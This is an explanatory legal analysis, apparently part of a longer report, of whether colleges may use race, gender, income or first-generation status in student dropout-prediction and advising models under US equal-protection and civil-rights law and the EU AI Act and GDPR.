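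Courts apply a test called strict scrutiny to policies that classify people by race. Such policies usually fail it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Strikes Down Affirmative Action at Harvard* (2023). Private colleges that accept federal funds face the same test because the Supreme Court reads Title VI as giving the same protection as the Constitution.

The test for gender is less strict, but a statistical difference between men and women may still not satisfy it. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court considered an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. Oklahoma defended the law with figures showing that police had arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of women. The Court struck down the law because the link between being male and driving drunk was too weak to justify treating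 all young men differently. Among the residential students Yu and colleagues studied, the dropout rates of men and women differed by less than two percentage points. A public college would have a hard time justifying giving gender its own weight because of a gap like that.

Title IX does not cover undergraduate admissions at private colleges, but it does cover how those colleges treat enrolled students. A private college therefore has more freedom to consider gender when it admits students than when it decides which of them to offer tutoring.

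### What the Supreme Court decided in 2023

From 2003 a college could treat race as one factor among many to enrol a diverse class, but the Supreme Court did not allow a public university to award points automatically to every minority applicant. A fixed weight on race in a regression works in much the same way, so a race-aware admissions formula was legally doubtful long before the recent ruling.

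In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, decided on 29 June 2023, the court struck down the admissions programmes of Harvard and the University of North Carolina. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court found that the universities' goals were too vague to measure and that their programmes used race to some applicants' disadvantage, relied on stereotypes and had no end point. The court also criticised their racial categories, which grouped South Asian applicants with East Asian ones and had no category for Middle Eastern applicants. Many student models use categories at least as broad, such as the single minority category in Yu and colleagues' study.

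The court still allows a college to consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected her life, if it judges her on her experiences as an individual. Under earlier rulings, an institution may also use race to remedy its own past discrimination, but not discrimination in society generally.

### From admissions to advising

The 2023 case was about admissions at selective universities, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on using a model to decide which students an adviser calls. The ruling does not directly control areas such as grants and contracts, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the law was already stricter there. Admissions was the only setting where the court had accepted diversity as a good enough reason to consider race. An advising office therefore can't assume it has more freedom than an admissions office had.

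Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changed. An essay from the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network, argues that the ruling's principles extend well beyond admissions and already appear in disputes over scholarships, housing and government contracts. On this reading, giving race a weight in any student score is unlawful. The ACLU (2023), a civil liberties organisation, emphasises the options the court left open, including race-neutral efforts to increase diversity. Hinojosa points out that the majority did not overrule the 2003 decision that allowed limited use of race. But this narrower reading mainly protects programmes that don't classify individual students by race, so it offers little help to a college whose model uses race.

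A college could still try to distinguish advising from admissions. Its goal would be easy to measure because it knows how many students return each year. It could set an end point by dropping race from the model once race stopped improving the predictions. Students who weren't called could still ask for help.

Opponents would answer that an office that can make only 60 calls has to pass over one student to call another, just as a selective college has to reject one applicant to admit another. They could also say that using race in a model means assuming something about a student because of her race, which the court condemned.

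The college would also have to show that it needed to use race, which is difficult because models that use race are usually about as accurate as models that don't. Its best evidence would be the course model from Virginia's community colleges, where adding race reduced an error in Black students' scores. But a court would probably ask why the college had not first tried the extra data that Bird and colleagues suggested.

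Two lawyers applied this test to Wisconsin's dropout warning system in interviews with García Mathewson in 2023. Kristin Woelfel of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that preventing dropout sounded like a compelling interest, but not if the system didn't work. Cody Venzke of the ACLU thought the system might violate civil rights if its labels stigmatised students without clearly helping them. The later estimate of a red label's effect would not have settled the matter, because it was consistent with no effect.

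Venzke suggested using data about whole schools instead of individual students where that would serve the purpose. Perdomo and colleagues' model for Wisconsin used school-level data, but this included the racial make-up of year groups and districts, so a cautious state would want to test a version without it.

A dispute over grants in Wisconsin is closer to advising than the Harvard case is, because it concerns students who are already enrolled. The state's Minority Undergraduate Retention Grant Program gives money to certain minority students. A state appeals court held in 2025 that the program violated the Equal Protection Clause, and the state's supreme court heard arguments in February 2026, as Hess (2026) reported for Wisconsin Public Radio. A grant reserved for some racial groups classifies students by race more obviously than a score in which race is one of 40 inputs. But the appeals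 court's decision suggests that helping students stay in college does not by itself justify using race.

### The February 2025 letter

On 14 February 2025 the U.S. Department of Education told schools and colleges to stop using race in admissions, scholarships, discipline, "administrative support" and much else. It said it would start checking compliance within 14 days and that institutions that did not comply could lose federal funding. "Administrative support" could easily cover an advising office that uses an aware model. In April the department also demanded that states and school districts certify that they complied with its interpretation of the law.

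A federal judge in Maryland struck down both the letter and the certification demand on 14 August 2025. The department dropped its appeal on 21 January 2026, according to Barclay Damon's *US Department of Education Drops Appeal Against Federal Court Case* (2026). The appeals court dismissed the case the next day, as Cullen and Dykman's *U.S. Department of Education Voluntarily Dismisses Appeal* (2026) reports. In a separate case, a court in New Hampshire permanently barred the government from enforcing, relying on or reviving the letter, according to the ACLU of New Hampshire.

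The letter therefore has no legal force. Title VI and the 2023 ruling still do, so its defeat did not make aware models lawful.

### Unequal results without intent

A blind model can raise a different legal problem called disparate impact, which occurs when a rule that ignores race has worse results for one racial group. For decades, the Education Department's Title VI regulations covered such rules. If a college's blind model had passed over struggling Black students more often than struggling white students, the department could have investigated. The college would then have had to show that the model was necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative was available. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that only the government could enforce these regulations, so students could not sue under them.

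The federal government has now abandoned this approach under Title VI:

- On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, according to Thompson Coburn's *DOJ Drops Disparate Impact Liability from Title VI*.
- On 10 December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its own regulations in *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025).
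- On 24 July 2026 the Education Department did the same in *Rescinding Portions of the Department of Education Title VI Regulations* (2026), which took effect that day.

The U.S. Department of Education argued that the old regulations had pushed schools into racial balancing by allowing demographic data alone to show that a school had broken the law. Sixty civil rights and education groups objected in the National Center for Youth Law's *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule* (2026) and called on the department to reinstate the protection those regulations had provided.

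In its guide for colleges, *Department of Education Ends Disparate Impact Enforcement Under Title VI* (2026), the law firm Nixon Peabody expects court challenges to the change, partly because the department did not ask for public comment first. According to the guide, the department can still act against intentional discrimination, and colleges must still keep compliance data and hand it over on request. The firm adds that state laws in California, New York, Illinois, Massachusetts, Rhode Island and elsewhere may still cover policies with unequal effects.

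A college with a blind model now faces less federal legal risk, even if the model works badly for one racial group. If the college found the same shortfall as in Virginia, these regulations would no longer require it to act, though in some states it might still have to.

### Income and first-generation status

A college can usually weight income or first-generation status in a model, set separate cut-offs for low-income or first-generation students, or reserve a programme for them. In 1973 the Supreme Court declined to treat poverty like race under the Constitution, and a college can easily show a rational link between low income and a need for support.

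The legal dispute begins when a college chooses one of these attributes because it correlates with race. A policy that doesn't mention race is still presumptively unconstitutional if its purpose is racial. Courts infer that purpose from the policy's history and effects, the events leading up to it, and what decision-makers said and wrote at the time.

Suppose two colleges use identical models that include first-generation status. The first college added it because a test on a past class showed that it helped identify students who later left. The second removed race from its model, then tried other inputs until the list of flagged students had the same racial make-up as before. The second college's emails and test results would give a court evidence of a racial purpose. Using a student's predicted probability of belonging to a minority group, as in Long's admissions study, would be even harder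 to defend.

In a Supreme Court brief, Students for Fair Admissions (2026), the organisation that brought the Harvard case, argues that schools are using racial proxies to evade the 2023 ruling. The brief also cites scholars who disagree. One of them, Deborah Hellman, holds that a university may adopt neutral policies to increase minority enrolment, because such policies do not treat individuals differently by race.

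Appeals courts also disagree about what challengers to a neutral policy must prove besides its purpose. The brief says the First and Fourth Circuits, which cover parts of the East Coast, ask whether a group still gets at least its share of places. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to review a Fourth Circuit decision that applied this test to a selective high school in Virginia. Justice Alito objected that the lower court had allowed intentional discrimination "so long as it is not too severe", according to Jenner & Block's *The Supreme Court Denies Certiorari in Coalition for TJ*.

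The brief uses Harvard in the 1920s to show how this test could fail. Harvard began to put more weight on "character" to admit fewer Jewish students, and their share of the class fell from 28% to under 15%. Jews were less than 4% of the American population, so comparing their share of the class with their share of the population would have shown no harm.

Philadelphia gave students from certain zip codes (US postcodes) an advantage in admission to its most selective high schools. On 2 February 2026, the Third Circuit held that the zip codes might be an unlawful proxy for race and sent the case back to the lower court, according to Ogletree Deakins' *Third Circuit Finds Zip Codes May Be Impermissible Proxy for Race*. A dropout model that includes postcodes is different if its weights come only from earlier students' outcomes. But a college that included postcodes in order to change the racial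 make-up of its call list would be closer to Philadelphia's position.

On 19 October 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about admissions criteria in Montgomery County, Maryland. The parents' group that brought the case, the Association for Education Fairness, asks in its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) whether someone who alleges that the criteria had a racial purpose must also show that they had a disparate impact. According to K-12 Dive, the outcome could affect policies in Boston, Philadelphia and New York. The court will probably rule by the summer of 2027.

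The ruling may be hard to apply to advising. Under almost any model, groups with lower dropout rates make up a smaller share of the students called than of those enrolled, so comparing the two shares would not show whether a college had discriminated.

### When colleges stop naming race

Some colleges are already replacing race with other categories. The EDU Ledger's *When Equity Changes Its Language, Who Gets Left Behind?* (2026) describes colleges broadening their diversity programmes under political pressure. Advocates warn that using low income or first-generation status instead of race makes Black students harder to track and serve. An opinion piece in the same publication, *When Inclusion Becomes Erasure* (2026), argues that merging programmes for particular groups makes colleges less accountable.

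A simple example supports part of this worry. Suppose a college has 200 Black students, 80 of whom are first-generation, and 800 other students, 160 of whom are first-generation. If it replaces a programme for Black students with one for first-generation students, 240 students qualify, and a third of them are Black. The other 120 Black students, whose parents have degrees, lose access even if they face discrimination. Long's results for Texas suggest that adding more inputs would not solve the problem.

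The law makes this hard to fix. If a college chooses a substitute for race because it identifies Black students, the substitute looks more like an unlawful proxy the more accurately it identifies them.

The college can more easily avoid losing track of Black students, because it can keep recording race for audits. If it published return rates only by first-generation status, nobody would notice a drop in the rate for Black students whose parents finished college.

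### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts special duties on AI systems that it lists as high-risk. In education, the list covers systems that:

- decide admission or assign people to institutions
- evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assess what level of education someone should receive
- detect cheating in tests

The list does not name dropout warning systems. A system that placed students in remedial courses would probably be covered, but the case is less clear for one that only prompted an adviser to call. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, but not those that profile individuals, which a student risk score does.

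EU data protection law also treats race differently from the other attributes. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organisations from processing data on racial or ethnic origin unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent. Gender, income and parents' education are ordinary personal data, so a college needs a lawful reason to use them but not one of these exceptions.

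The AI Act permits organisations to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems, but only when this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be adequate. The organisation must restrict access to the data and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The rest of data protection law still applies. A vendor could use students' ethnicity to check a model's errors, but could not rely on this permission to make ethnicity a predictor. An EU directive from 2000 also bans direct discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in education, though countries may adopt measures to offset disadvantages.

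As written in 2024, the permission covered only providers, usually vendors, although the college is more likely to have the group labels. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to organisations that use the systems, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The package also postponed the duties for high-risk education systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. As of December 2026, those duties do not yet apply to a college's model, but data protection law does.

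### Three uses of race under American law

| Use of race | Admissions | Tutoring or advising |
|---|---|---|
| As a predictor | Unlawful | Probably unlawful, but the Supreme Court has not ruled |
| Only in an audit | Measuring errors is lawful; some responses are unsettled | Measuring errors is lawful; some responses are unsettled |
| Different cut-offs | Unlawful | Probably unlawful, but the Supreme Court has not ruled |

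These answers assume that the college receives federal money and is not remedying its own past discrimination.

If changing only the race on a student's record moves her score across the cut-off, race alone decides whether she is flagged. That is true even when race is one of dozens of inputs, though a college might argue that race then does not decide who gets help. The 2023 case did not settle when a decision counts as based on race, because both universities admitted considering it.

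An audit does not treat any student differently, and colleges have to keep compliance data anyway. Nixon Peabody adds that this data can help a college defend itself by showing that it applied neutral criteria consistently. It is harder to say what a college may do with the results.

On 18 August 2026 the Education Department sent schools a letter about discipline. The department said that a school commits race discrimination if it evaluates the racial outcomes of its discipline policies and makes decisions because of those outcomes, as Walsh (2026) reported in *Education Department Tells Schools Race Can’t Factor Into Student Discipline*. According to K-12 Dive, the department accepted that outcome data could be evidence in a discrimination case but said they could not replace proof of intent. The letter is not binding law and concerns discipline rather than prediction, but it shows how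 the department might view a college that changed its model after a racial audit.

Suppose an audit finds that a blind model understates Black students' risk. The college could add high school transcripts for all students and keep them if they made predictions more accurate overall. That would be fairly safe legally, because the college would have a reason for the change that did not depend on race. The law is unsettled on whether the college could choose a slightly less accurate blind model because its errors are more equal between racial groups, or train a model under a racial fairness constraint. In both cases the finished model would ignore race, but the college would have shaped it because of racial outcomes. Correcting Black students' scores directly would use race in each student's prediction and carry the same legal risk as an aware model.

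Setting different cut-offs by race is at least as hard to defend as using race as a predictor, because the college openly applies a different rule to each racial group. If a college offered tutoring to Black students flagged at 0.25 and to everyone else flagged at 0.30, the policy would have to pass strict scrutiny. The college could normally use the same two cut-offs for first-generation students and everyone else, unless it had chosen first-generation status as a stand-in for race.
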